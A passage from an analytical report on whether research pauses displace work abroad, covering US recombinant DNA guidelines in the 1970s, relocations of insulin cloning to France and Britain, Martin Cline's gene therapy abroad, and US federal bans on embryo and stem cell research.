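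Companies that spent only their own money could legally ignore the guidelines. Teichmann writes that the few firms then doing recombinant DNA work largely followed them anyway, and Cook-Deegan says the same of privately funded researchers in general. Both claims deserve some caution because no law required companies to disclose their experiments. But companies had good reason to comply. Congress was considering bills that would also cover industry laboratories, which Time's *Doomsday* described as "previously unregulated", and a scandal would have made those bills more likely to pass.

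Some companies later did more than follow the rules, even though companies were the group freest to leave the system. Around 1980, firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their proposals to the NIH committee for review, according to LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee. He recalls this in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time.

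### Forecasts that America would lose the work

In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA. Public nervousness had recently led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to impose a moratorium on some of the work, though the council had since lifted it. None of the federal bills passed, which Teichmann attributes partly to lobbying by drug manufacturers and by scientists who worried that the United States would lose its scientific lead.

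A country that pauses research can lose its lead because others continue, even if no work moves abroad. One witness at a hearing on recombinant DNA argued along these lines, doubting that even an absolute American ban would end the research everywhere else. The witness was surely right, since laboratories in western and eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan were already doing it by 1977.

Teichmann's account of the lobbying includes no case of relocation or substitution. The lobbyists were forecasting how scientists would respond to bills that would have imposed stricter and more permanent limits than the guidelines. Congress passed none of them, so nobody found out whether scientists would have left. The experience of 1974 to 1977 can't refute the forecast because it only shows how people behaved under a short voluntary halt and under funding rules.

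Cook-Deegan also attributes the defeat of the bills to scientists' growing agreement that an accident was unlikely, the cloning of the first mammalian genes, which drew attention to the benefits, and NIH's having begun to admit non-scientists to its committee. The fear of losing ground to foreign rivals was therefore one of several factors, and it is hard to tell how many votes it changed.

The few recorded moves from these years do not fit the forecast well. Mertz left for England after her doctorate, but Yi writes that she gave up genetic engineering because its social and ethical implications troubled her. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher, moved in the other direction and had been in the United States for only six months when he began cloning the rat insulin gene in San Francisco in early 1977. Boyer's company, Genentech, started in California in 1976, the year the guidelines appeared,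 and its founders evidently saw no need to start in Europe. But two people and one company prove little, and Genentech was exempt from the rules. Researchers did take a few gene experiments abroad, but the documented cases come from 1978 to 1980.

Cook-Deegan's review is of limited help in counting moves abroad because he was looking for violations of the rules, and an American biologist who took a job in Zurich and obeyed the Swiss rules would not have broken any. Finding people like that would require searching job histories and grant records.

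### Whether Europe had laxer rules

Americans who wanted to avoid the guidelines by working abroad needed a country with looser rules. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told California state legislators that every country with the scientific ability to do the experiments had begun work on safeguards since the conference (*Testimony/California State Legislature*, 1977). She was trying to reassure them, and beginning work on safeguards is very different from enforcing them. But if she was right, no capable country was ignoring the problem.

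*The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) examines the response in about thirty-two states. Russell found that other countries often adopted the American or British safeguards with modifications, and that scientists, who were well organised internationally, kept the largest say in the decisions despite the political controversy. Borrowing on this scale would have reduced the differences between countries' rules, though some modifications could have made them laxer.

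A British government working party on recombinant DNA techniques reported in January 1975, a month before the Asilomar conference. Britain later set up a national advisory group that, unlike the American committees, included trade union representatives who spoke for laboratory workers. In *Molecular Politics*, a history of the rules in the two countries, Wright finds that this representation made British policy differ from American policy between 1976 and 1978. Britain was not necessarily stricter about every experiment, but because unions helped to make its rules, it seems unlikely that people would have moved work there to avoid regulation.

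If Europe had laxer rules than the United States, they were most likely its rules on viruses. Members of the recombinant DNA committee at EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, thought NIH had the risks of virus work backwards, because a complete virus has evolved to infect cells, whereas a piece of its DNA inside a laboratory bacterium has lost most of that ability. John Tooze, who led EMBO at one time, went to Washington in December 1977 and told NIH that its rules on viruses were nonsense. If European governments shared this view, an American who wanted to copy tumour-virus genes might have found looser rules in Europe.

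But EMBO could not write national rules. It was also trying to persuade NIH to relax its rules, which would have removed Americans' reason to come to Europe. The British scientist Ken Murray tested the risks of such an experiment for EMBO under the second-strictest level of containment at Porton Down, a British government laboratory.

On the available evidence, scientists had no obvious rule-free country in Europe to go to, but some may have found easier terms for particular experiments. Russell's finding about modified rules suggests that containment requirements differed between countries. To settle whether a refuge existed, one would need to compare what Britain, France, Switzerland and West Germany each required in 1976 and 1977 for the same experiment, such as copying a mouse virus in E. coli.

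### Why scientists observed the halt

Cook-Deegan knew of no violation, and the National Library of Medicine calls the halt "universally observed", though nobody can be sure of that. A later breach shows how little outsiders could see. When Ullrich cloned the insulin gene in early 1977, he used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues and a senior NIH official knew within weeks, but the press did not report it until the end of September. A researcher who broke the 1974 halt alone and told no one might never have been noticed.

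Even so, scientists probably observed the halt. It lasted seven months, hardly long enough to set up a laboratory in another country, and the promised meeting gave them a date to wait for. They also gave up little by waiting, because the letter covered only the experiments that worried people most and left them plenty of related work.

The field was also small, and rivals depended on one another for materials, so a researcher who ignored the moratorium risked losing supplies as well as colleagues' goodwill. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) reports that Boyer supplied Berg's group with an enzyme for cutting DNA. It also describes how Andrew Lewis, a government scientist who had made a hybrid of SV40 and a human virus, wanted to send samples only to laboratories that could handle them safely.

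Peterson notes that many of the early researchers had trained as biochemists and knew little about the routines that keep germs from infecting people in the lab. Microbiologists warned them of a danger to themselves and their students. Cook-Deegan thinks this worry explains why researchers complied at first. Later, he says, scientists understood that a breach could destroy public trust and bring down the whole research effort.

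Charles Thomas of Harvard is a useful check on this explanation because he did not share the worry. He sat on the committee that wrote the NIH guidelines, but he said openly that the dangers were imaginary. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that NIH lacked one of the required documents for his experiments. Investigators at Harvard and NIH concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules, but his grants for recombinant DNA work were on hold for five months during the investigation. So at least one sceptic also complied, and NIH's power to cut off his funds gave him a reason to do so even though he didn't believe in the hazard.

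Scientists continued to compete during the halt. They had agreed to postpone some experiments, which is easier than agreeing not to seek an advantage over one another. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA, and Berg and Morrow knew about the plan. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the technology for the sake of safety. Yi finds little evidence of effective regulation in the commercial races that followed.

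Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have lost patience with heavier rules. He compares the early period to a few laps under a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers hold their positions, and a permanent restriction to a device that limits every car's speed. The insulin race partly supports him. The first known breach of the rules came as laboratories in San Francisco and at Harvard competed day by day, while the NIH committee met once a quarter. NIH's investigators accepted that the breach had begun as a misunderstanding, though a court later questioned how thorough they had been.

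### Why countries relaxed their rules together

Revised NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979, and the NIH revised them again in 1980. Teichmann estimates that the changes freed about a third of the work from restrictions. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters writes that by about 1982 local institutions had taken over what little oversight remained. Walters adds that several other industrial countries seem to have relaxed their policies "roughly in parallel".

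Susan Wright attributes this to pressure from interested parties. In her book she argues that great uncertainty about the risks persisted throughout, so the science did not dictate a particular policy. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, goes further, arguing that governments, transnational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public settled the matter by pursuing their own interests, without first resolving the technical problems. Governments came to see biotechnology as an industry they could lose to other countries, so each had reason not to regulate it more strictly than the others did.

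Industry had access to the officials who made the rules. According to documents Wright cites, the NIH director met representatives of private industry on 2 June 1976, three weeks before he issued the guidelines. Health department officials met representatives of the drug manufacturers in October 1978, less than three months before the revision took effect. But regulators routinely meet the companies they regulate, and the dates don't show what the companies gained from these meetings.

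Her comparison of Britain and America is better evidence. Experts in both countries could read the same studies, but their governments followed different policies between 1976 and 1978, while unions had a voice in Britain. The policies should not have diverged if evidence about risk alone had determined them. After 1978, in her account, concern about international competitiveness overcame the unions' reservations, and the two policies became similar again.

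The rival explanation is that the experiments proved safer than people had feared. The timing fits this explanation too, because much of the evidence arrived just before the rules changed. In May 1977 researchers in Seattle reported that the carrier Ullrich had used, when paired with weakened bacteria, was one of the safest combinations available. Murray's study for EMBO put the DNA of polyoma, a tumour virus, into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the mice became infected. In early 1978 American and European scientists met at Ascot, near London, to review the risks of virus experiments. (EMBO dates the workshop to 31 March, which is when the US government published the report, but the official records Wright cites date it to 27–29 January.) NIH afterwards stopped requiring the second-strictest containment for virus experiments.

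Tooze, whose recollections EMBO published, considers the workshop a turning point and clearly thinks the scientific argument won. But he also remembers that the Americans arrived anxious to find a way to dismantle their own rules, and that many members of the EMBO committee wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments themselves. The people judging the risk therefore had something to gain from a low estimate, though that doesn't make their data wrong.

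NIH's choices about which rules to relax favour the evidence-based explanation over pressure from industry. NIH mostly relaxed rules on organisms for which researchers had produced reassuring results. If industry pressure had decided the matter, NIH would probably have freed large-scale production early, since companies needed it to make anything they could sell, but the 1980 guidelines still prohibited experiments with more than ten litres of culture. However, the committee also reviewed companies' production plans, and Fredrickson was pleased that it had helped to prevent delays in manufacturing.

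Some of those who had asked for the halt changed their minds as well. By early 1979 Singer was complaining that NIH was relaxing its rules too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to turn the remaining mandatory rules into a voluntary code. They too had an interest in freer research, but that had also been true in 1974, when they called for the halt.

Shared evidence and shared fear of competition would each have led governments to relax their rules in parallel, so that pattern can't show which account is right. The most plausible reading is that new evidence made relaxation defensible, and competition made governments quicker to accept the remaining uncertainty. Wright's detailed comparison also covers only two countries, a narrow basis for explaining what a dozen or more governments did.

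Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. He served on the committee and admired it, and he does not explain how he reached the figure, so it is an informed guess. If other countries had similar rules in the same years, the United States would also have lost little of its lead, because its rivals would have been delayed too.

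Fredrickson writes in his preface that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so made it harder to find out how large the risks were. Murray's polyoma study, for example, joined a tumour virus to bacterial DNA, one of the experiments that Berg's group had asked scientists to put off. Scientists had agreed to stop some of the work that could show whether their research was safe, as had happened with the safety problem at Los Alamos during the first test moratorium.

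If Wright is even partly right, the fear of displacement had an effect without any displacement. A government that expects research to leave may weaken its safeguards to keep it, which raises the hazard at home even though no laboratory has moved. A leakage rate that counts only relocated experiments would be zero and would miss this harm. With recombinant DNA the harm was probably slight, since the research turned out to carry no special danger, but the governments that relaxed their rules in the late 1970s could not yet be sure of that.

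## Gene experiments taken abroad or around the rules, 1978–80

The gene experiments that moved out of the United States did so while the NIH guidelines were in force, not during the voluntary halt. Two of the best-documented moves came from a race to make human insulin in bacteria. The winners could expect drug-company contracts and perhaps a Nobel Prize, but the guidelines blocked the most direct method.

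### The race for human insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered cattle and pigs. A rumour spread that supplies would soon run short because people were eating less meat and diabetes was becoming more common. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* says the worry was unfounded but won geneticists some much-needed support. Eli Lilly, the main US producer of animal insulin, had a business to protect. By 1977, according to the US National Science Foundation, it had signed contracts with two research teams trying to make insulin by different methods.

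To clone the insulin gene, scientists had to get bacteria to carry and copy it. Axel Ullrich, who first did this with the rat gene in San Francisco, started with insulin-producing tissue from 200 rats. He extracted the messenger RNA, the working copies that cells make of their active genes, and used an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. He inserted the DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmids into bacteria. Such tissue contains messenger RNA from many genes, so a scientist could not know beforehand which fragments the bacteria would take up. The NIH guidelines were strictest where unknown fragments might be most dangerous to people.

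Ullrich needed a P3 laboratory to work with rat DNA. For human DNA he would have needed P4, the strictest level, and he could later recall only one such laboratory in the United States.

Even P3 laboratories were scarce. Gil (1978) reported in *A Scientific Race* that Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had spent the past year in one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because Harvard's own did not open until 31 October 1978. By July 1978 the team had bacteria making rat proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, and the obvious next step was to try the human gene.

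### Lilly's laboratory near Strasbourg

Lilly got around the P4 requirement by setting up a laboratory in France, where the rules allowed work with human genetic material in the equivalent of an American P3 laboratory. Ullrich described the French laboratory under oath in August 1995, in the University of California's patent and contract suit against Lilly (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, *Transcript of Proceedings at Trial*, 1995). Lilly set it up in about three months, at a plant near Strasbourg that normally made perfume. Ullrich said the purpose was to clone the human sequence before this was possible in the United States.

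Ullrich worked there for several periods between August and late October 1978, using messenger RNA from a human tumour that made insulin. French rules did not let a researcher work alone, so a Lilly employee, Paul Burnett, watched him and countersigned the logbook. Ullrich obtained several clones, and later analysis in San Francisco showed that they contained parts of the human gene's sequence. He left for a job at Genentech before finishing the work.

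A company spending its own money could legally ignore the NIH guidelines, but Lilly still went to France. Its partners at the University of California, San Francisco, had done their rat insulin research with NIH support. They had also just been through the scandal over Ullrich's uncertified plasmid, in which he had to destroy his first rat clones and a Senate committee took up the matter. A second breach could have harmed the laboratory far more than the first. Lilly, too, would have attracted unwelcome attention if it had openly ignored the guidelines in Indiana. The company seems to have taken the American rules seriously enough to follow them at home, but to have seen nothing wrong with doing the same experiment under easier rules elsewhere.

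Ullrich was recalling events from seventeen years earlier, as a witness for the side suing Lilly, and his memory had gaps. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Transcript of Proceedings at Trial* (1995) for the following day shows that he could not remember a February 1977 meeting at which, according to the university's own report, he had learned of the plasmid problem. But he is unlikely to have forgotten why he spent weeks in a converted corner of a French perfume plant, and he had no obvious reason to invent an explanation.

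The laboratory near Strasbourg was one containment level below the P4 that the US guidelines required for human DNA. Without that requirement, Ullrich would presumably have used the P3 laboratory in San Francisco where he had cloned the rat gene, and he testified that the equipment in France was essentially the same. The French site also had a second person and a logbook from the start, whereas the San Francisco laboratory had introduced its logbook only after the first experiments. The American rule failed to make this experiment safer, but moving it to France probably left the hazard about the same as it would have been in San Francisco.

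Once the laboratory existed, Lilly also used it for work that had less need to leave the United States. Ullrich experimented there with hamster insulin DNA, which Lilly's scientists hoped to alter so that it would produce human insulin. Since the guidelines allowed rat DNA at P3, they presumably allowed hamster DNA too. Counting only the experiments with human DNA would therefore understate how many were displaced. It is unclear how long the French work went on. One of Ullrich's letters about it is dated 16 March 1979, but he denied writing the date and said he had stopped such work by then.

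Lilly gained little time by going abroad, because Ullrich began working on the full human sequence at Genentech in California in 1979, once the revised US guidelines took effect.

### Gilbert at Porton Down

Gilbert's team also went to Europe in the summer of 1978, to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying over with students, postdoctoral researchers and essentially a laboratory in a kit. They worked for a month in a P4 laboratory, where everyone changed all their clothes on entering and showered on leaving. Gas masks were at hand in case an alarm went off and the staff had to sterilise the whole place.

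Gilbert and Lilly probably did not go to Britain for looser rules, since they worked in gas masks in a germ-warfare laboratory. Yi confirms that the laboratory's level, P4, was what the American guidelines required for human insulin DNA. Chira, however, wrote in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, that the experiment could only take place in Britain "because of less stringent regulations". Chira was also wrong that Britain was the only possible place, since Ullrich was doing an equivalent experiment in France at about the same time.

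Gilbert more likely went to England because he could get into a P4 laboratory there and not in the United States. He had already spent a year borrowing another university's P3 laboratory because Harvard didn't have one. He met the American standard for physical containment, but British rules may have been easier in some other respect, such as which weakened bacteria he could use, and Chira may have heard about that.

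Gilbert's trip to Porton Down was a real case of relocation, but the rule largely achieved its purpose. He worked at a stricter containment level than the P3 laboratory in Massachusetts where he would probably have cloned the human gene without the rule.

The experiment failed. The rat and human insulin genes are very similar, so the team used a piece of the rat gene as a tag to find the human one. In the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert explains that the glass plates the team had brought from Harvard carried traces of rat insulin DNA from earlier work, and the method was sensitive enough to pick them up. The team thought it had found the human gene and discovered only after returning home that it had isolated the rat gene again. Harvard's biohazards officer then told recombinant DNA researchers to clean their glassware with acid.

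At home, the team could have checked the result and repeated the experiment within days of the mistake, but its month in England was over. Chira reported that the scientists planned to try again there in January 1979.

### Genes made from chemicals

Genentech avoided the P4 requirement without leaving California. Its co-founder Herbert Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and, Yi writes, had seen breaches of the rules derail other people's experiments. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital in southern California, to build an artificial insulin gene from chemicals.

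The breach in Ullrich's laboratory can hardly have been Boyer's main reason, because researchers there were only just learning of the problem in February 1977, and Ullrich did not destroy his clones until March. The P4 requirement, dating from June 1976, is a more convincing reason. Riggs and Itakura also had a scientific reason. *Making, Cloning, and the Expression of Human Insulin Genes in Bacteria* (Riggs, 2020) presents the great question of the time as whether people could design and chemically make new genes that worked in bacteria. Riggs and Itakura succeeded first with somatostatin, another hormone. Some of this research would therefore probably have gone ahead whatever the guidelines required.

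Insulin suited the method because it is a small protein made of two short chains. Gil reported that Itakura's group built a stretch of DNA for each chain and inserted each into its own plasmid. The bacteria made each chain as part of a larger protein of their own, which carried it safely out of the cell. The scientists then had trouble joining the two chains in the right shape. In September 1978, while Ullrich was still making his trips to France, Genentech announced that it had produced human insulin. Gilbert told Gil that the process was inefficient and would work only for small genes.

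The artificial gene faced fewer restrictions because its makers knew exactly what it contained. The strictest guidelines were meant to guard against unknown pieces of animal and viral DNA, which a gene assembled from chemicals does not have, so the exemption had a safety justification. Bacteria that produced a human hormone might still have been dangerous, but the danger would have been the same with the natural gene.

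Whether this was displacement depends on how the work is defined. If the work is "making human insulin in bacteria", restrictions on some teams helped another succeed first, which looks like substitution. Invention & Technology supports this reading by describing Gilbert's team as hampered by heavier legal restrictions than Genentech's. But the guidelines restricted a hazardous way of making insulin, and Genentech used a less hazardous one. Even if every prevented experiment with natural human DNA had led to one with artificial DNA, the risk-weighted leakage would have been well below 100%.

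Restrictions can thus push scientists towards safer methods, where these exist, as well as towards other countries. Gilbert's criticism was fair in 1978, because building a gene from scratch was then far less practical for a protein much larger than insulin. A team working on such a protein might have had to wait or go abroad.

### Biogen and Maniatis

Two other moves often come up as examples of flight from American regulation. Thomas Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, left for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. The science journalist Victor McElheny mentions both in the Xconomy article *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*. He writes that researchers and investors still feared a patchwork of American rules after Congress had stopped pursuing legislation.

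The evidence that Biogen chose Geneva to escape American restrictions is thin. Several of the scientists behind the company already worked in Europe, including Ken Murray in Edinburgh and Bernard Mach in Geneva, so it had an ordinary reason to open a laboratory there. The threat of restrictions was also receding when Biogen made its choice. By McElheny's own account, the main Senate bill had stalled in September 1977 and NIH had begun relaxing its rules soon afterwards. The NIH guidelines would not have bound a private company in America anyway.

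Gilbert's role as a founder of Biogen supports McElheny's reading, since few people had more experience of how inconvenient the American rules could be. Investors might also have worried about laws that Congress had yet to pass. Minutes or letters in which the founders compared Geneva with an American site would settle the matter. Without them, Biogen is at best a possible case of displacement.

Maniatis's move from Harvard to Cold Spring Harbor is easier to connect with regulation, although the same federal rules applied in both places. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban on gene splicing, which would have covered Harvard. If that local dispute drove him out, it displaced his work to a laboratory that, according to McElheny, had tighter security.

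A city is also about the easiest place to leave, because a biologist who moves from Massachusetts to New York keeps the same language and funders and many of the same colleagues. But moving to New York did not guarantee freedom from restrictions. Its legislature passed a restrictive bill of its own, which the governor vetoed in the summer of 1977 after biologists lobbied hard against it.

### Martin Cline in Jerusalem and Naples

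While the insulin researchers worked with bacteria, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to put genes into patients. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's committee on human experiments for permission to try this on people with sickle cell disease. He planned to take cells from the patient, mix them with DNA carrying a working gene and return them, hoping they would multiply and make healthy blood.

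The application went badly. UCLA had one committee for human subjects and another for recombinant DNA, and at first each deferred to the other. To avoid the recombinant DNA committee, Cline's team proposed cutting up the DNA before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan considers this approach arguably more dangerous and less likely to help the patient. Boyer had also avoided the guidelines, but with a safer method.

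After more than a year without a decision, Cline went abroad. On 10 and 11 July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman at Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem, and on 15 and 16 July he treated a 16-year-old girl in Naples. Both had beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He irradiated part of their bone marrow to make room for the treated cells. The day after the second treatment in Naples, UCLA's committee turned down his plan because it wanted more experiments in mice first. All four outside experts UCLA consulted had judged the experiment premature.

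The main official account is *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a ruling by the Departmental Appeals Board, a US health department tribunal. Israel had safeguards. The hospital's committee reviewed Cline's plan, and someone there asked both UCLA and NIH whether the recombinant DNA guidelines covered it. The check failed because the plan stated that he would not use recombinant DNA, and he then used it. He told his Israeli colleagues this by telephone after he had returned to America. In Naples he needed only the spoken approval of the head of one division.

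Israel's Health Ministry learned of the treatment from the Los Angeles Times in October, according to JTA's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering*. The ministry's acting director general then defended the treatment as an attempt to cure a dangerously ill patient. Cline also said he had acted for his patients. Cook-Deegan doubts this, pointing out that Cline misled the patients about the DNA and had never tested the exact procedure in animals. Both women later benefited from conventional treatment and lived for more than a decade.

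### The penalties that followed Cline home

Cline admitted what he had done and did not dispute that American rules applied to him in Israel and Italy. UCLA had promised the government that its staff would seek approval before any research that put people at risk, including work with institutions elsewhere. By 1980 the guidelines on recombinant DNA also covered all research of that kind sponsored by a university that received NIH support. Cline had used NIH money for the early stages of the work and other UCLA-administered money for the treatments. The rules therefore depended on his employer and his funding, which did not change when he worked abroad.

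In October 1980 UCLA asked him to step down from his administrative post. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) quotes a vice-chancellor who insisted that this had nothing to do with any charges. An NIH committee concluded in May 1981 that Cline had violated both sets of rules. NIH then adopted its recommendations:

- Cline needed NIH's approval of a written assurance before each new study on people.
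- He needed advance permission from both UCLA's biosafety committee and NIH for recombinant DNA work covered by the guidelines.
- NIH sent the committee's report to every institute that was funding him, so that each could reconsider his grants.
- Reviewers of his future applications would also receive the report.

One institute went further and withheld $162,283 for the second year of a grant for gene transfer in mice. Cline had applied for the grant in late June 1980, about two weeks before he treated the woman in Jerusalem. He wrote in the application that the design of human treatments must await the results of the mouse experiments. He appealed the penalty, arguing among other things that UCLA's review had been slow and lacked expertise. The board accepted that this might help explain his decision but not that it excused him, and upheld the penalty in August 1982.

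A National Academies timeline states that NIH barred Cline from funding, but according to the appeal ruling, NIH only withheld money from one grant and put conditions on the others. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline lost several grants and found new ones much harder to get, but remained a scientist. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the heaviest penalty, and a fitting one for someone who may have been seeking fame.

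NIH had no equivalent power over Lilly. Ullrich obeyed French rules in a French laboratory that a private company had paid for, and nobody appears to have punished either of them. The United States could have regulated such work only by applying its rules to what American companies did abroad with their own money, and it did not apply those rules to privately funded work even at home.

Cline's case is also a less direct test of a pause than the insulin cases, because nobody had declared a halt to gene therapy in 1980. He went abroad because one university's committee was slow and sceptical. But his case shows that a researcher might take an experiment abroad to escape a delay of little more than a year, and that penalties at home may not deter someone who expects to become famous. The penalties may have deterred others, though nobody can count the scientists who considered copying him and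 decided not to.

The list of known violations is uncertain. Cook-Deegan counts only two breaches of the guidelines in federally funded work, by Ullrich's laboratory and by Cline. But *Commentary on “…Let No One Split Asunder”* (Curd 2016) names another scientist, Ian Kennedy, whom NIH also found to have violated them. Cook-Deegan's careful review for a presidential commission missed a case that NIH had investigated, so it could certainly have missed moves abroad that broke no rule.

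### Six cases and four tests

| Case | Timing | Cause | Amount | Safeguards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly near Strasbourg, 1978 | Met | Met: sworn testimony | One laboratory, mainly one researcher, for parts of three months | Below the US requirement, but similar to the laboratory at home | Relocation |
| Gilbert at Porton Down, 1978 | Met | Met: his own account | One team for a month | P4, as US rules required | Relocation, with no loss of containment |
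| Genentech and City of Hope, 1977–78 | Met | Partly met: the rules mattered, but so did scientific interest | One project | Safer method | Safer substitute |
| Biogen in Geneva, from 1978 | Met | Not met: no record of the reason | One company laboratory | Not known | Unproven |
| Maniatis at Cold Spring Harbor | Unclear | Plausible, but not documented | One scientist | Stricter | Possible relocation within the US |
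| Cline in Israel and Italy, 1980 | Met | Largely met: he left while UCLA was withholding approval | Two patients | Weaker, especially in Italy | Relocation to escape a review |

The leakage rate implied by these cases depends heavily on the denominator. Two American teams are known to have wanted to clone the insulin gene from human tissue while the P4 requirement was an obstacle, and both went to Europe. Among those teams, the leakage rate was 100%, although both probably did less abroad than they would have done at home. For recombinant DNA research as a whole, the rate was probably very small, since NIH funded most of the field and only a handful of moves are on record. Opponents of a pause could fairly cite the 100% figure for a small group of rivals pursuing one valuable result, but it would be a poor guide to how most scientists behaved.

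## US bans on federal funding of embryo and stem cell research, 1974–2009

The US government restricted embryo research on moral grounds, not because the research was hazardous. Opponents objected to destroying human embryos or to making taxpayers pay for it. The case is relevant to this report because the government withdrew only public money, as it later did in its funding pauses on pathogen research, and because researchers have published measurements of the effects.

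The formula for risk-weighted leakage applies differently when the objection to the research is moral. People who think destroying an embryo is wrong consider it equally wrong in Singapore and Boston, so for them the hazard ratio is one, and each experiment that moves cancels out one that stopped. People who object only to government involvement are satisfied once federal funding stops, even if all the work continues elsewhere.

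### How the loss of a review board became a ban

In 1974, after protests over experiments on aborted fetuses, Congress imposed a moratorium on most research on living fetuses until a new national commission reported. The commission recommended allowing most of the research under conditions, and the government adopted most of these recommendations as federal rules. The rules also barred federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project.

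The board worked from 1977 to 1980. It judged some IVF research acceptable, but the health secretary never accepted its advice. The government then moved the board's budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics, which wrote reports but did not review research proposals. The rule requiring the board's review stayed in force, so nobody could get federal money for IVF research.

The bar on federal funding arose because the executive branch failed to replace a board that its own rules required, not because Congress voted for it. Cook-Deegan says it was really a ban, though people called it a de facto moratorium. Otis Bowen, health secretary under President Reagan, meant to set up a new board but left office just before signing its charter. The bar lasted until 1993.

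Research continued at private centres, which paid for it with patients' fees, donations and other non-federal money. *Infertility* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found that the moratorium had eliminated the government's "most direct line of authority" for influencing embryo research and infertility treatment and preventing unacceptable practices (quoted in Cook-Deegan). Cook-Deegan adds that the government could not even monitor the work. NIH also could not discipline IVF researchers through their grants, as it did with Thomas and Cline, because it did not fund this work.

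Patients may have suffered too. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted Ted Weiss, a New York congressman, complaining that infertile couples were "spending their life savings on treatment that doesn't work" because the government would not study it properly. Weiss was campaigning to change the policy, but it was harder for couples to learn which treatments worked without publicly funded trials.

Little of this private work was clearly displaced by the ban on federal funding. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978, before the US ban took hold, and clinics with paying patients would have offered the treatment whatever NIH did. The ban mainly prevented public research that might have accompanied the clinics' work and provided a means of setting standards.

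Congress lifted the ban in 1993, but after Republicans won the 1994 elections, it attached a new one to NIH's annual budget. The Dickey-Wicker amendment prohibits spending NIH money on creating embryos for research or on research that destroys them. Lawmakers expected private research to continue, so critics can't call its survival an unforeseen consequence.

State law did not consistently fill the gap. In the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (2000), the legal scholar Lori Andrews found that some type of embryonic stem cell research was legal in almost every state. Nine states banned research on IVF embryos, some with prison sentences as a penalty. California required every tissue bank to be licensed but exempted the handling of embryonic and fetal tissue, so this contested work faced less oversight there than ordinary tissue banking.

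### The stem cell limit of August 2001

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. His method destroyed the embryo. He used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, because federal funding was in doubt. A laboratory that has isolated such cells can keep them dividing as a "line" and share them with others.

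The Clinton administration's lawyers concluded that federal money could pay for research on embryonic stem cells if private money had paid for isolating them. NIH invited proposals in August 2000. President Bush put them on hold when he took office and announced his own policy on 9 August 2001. The government would fund research on stem cell lines that already existed, but not the creation of new lines or any work on them. The policy did not restrict research funded by companies, donors or states.

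This policy limited federal funding for the field but also provided the first real federal money for it. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) notes that NIH under Clinton had asked for proposals but made no grants. Many scientists still saw the policy as a restriction, because they had expected more and because mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, making them less useful for treating patients.

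Anyone who took federal grants and also used newer stem cell lines needed a separate laboratory. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, said he was limiting his effort in the field because raising private money and equipping another laboratory took too much time. President Obama lifted the funding limit in March 2009.

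### American papers fell behind and then recovered

In an early study, *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers from November 1998 to the end of 2004 that had used or derived human embryonic stem cells. From 2002, foreign teams published significantly more of these papers than American teams did. Among the papers from 2002 to 2004 that the study weighted by journal, 32 were American, 53 were foreign and 23 came from mixed teams. But new American institutions kept entering the field about as fast as foreign ones, and American papers tended to appear in more prominent journals.

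Such a gap might have arisen because American science was losing ground in every field, not because of the policy, so Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, added comparison groups. He counted research papers published up to 2006 that cited Thomson's 1998 discovery. He did the same for the first paper on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also dates from 1998 but caused no moral dispute, and for 50 randomly chosen, highly cited papers from that year. American scientists had written 36% of the papers citing Thomson's discovery, compared with 47% of those citing the RNA interference paper and 46% of those citing the 50 random papers.

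Furman and colleagues tracked how the shortfall changed from year to year. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, counted the papers that cited them each year, and sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. They used the pattern for RNA interference to estimate how American stem cell research would have developed, relative to foreign research, without the policy change.

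By this measure, American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002–03, but only 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

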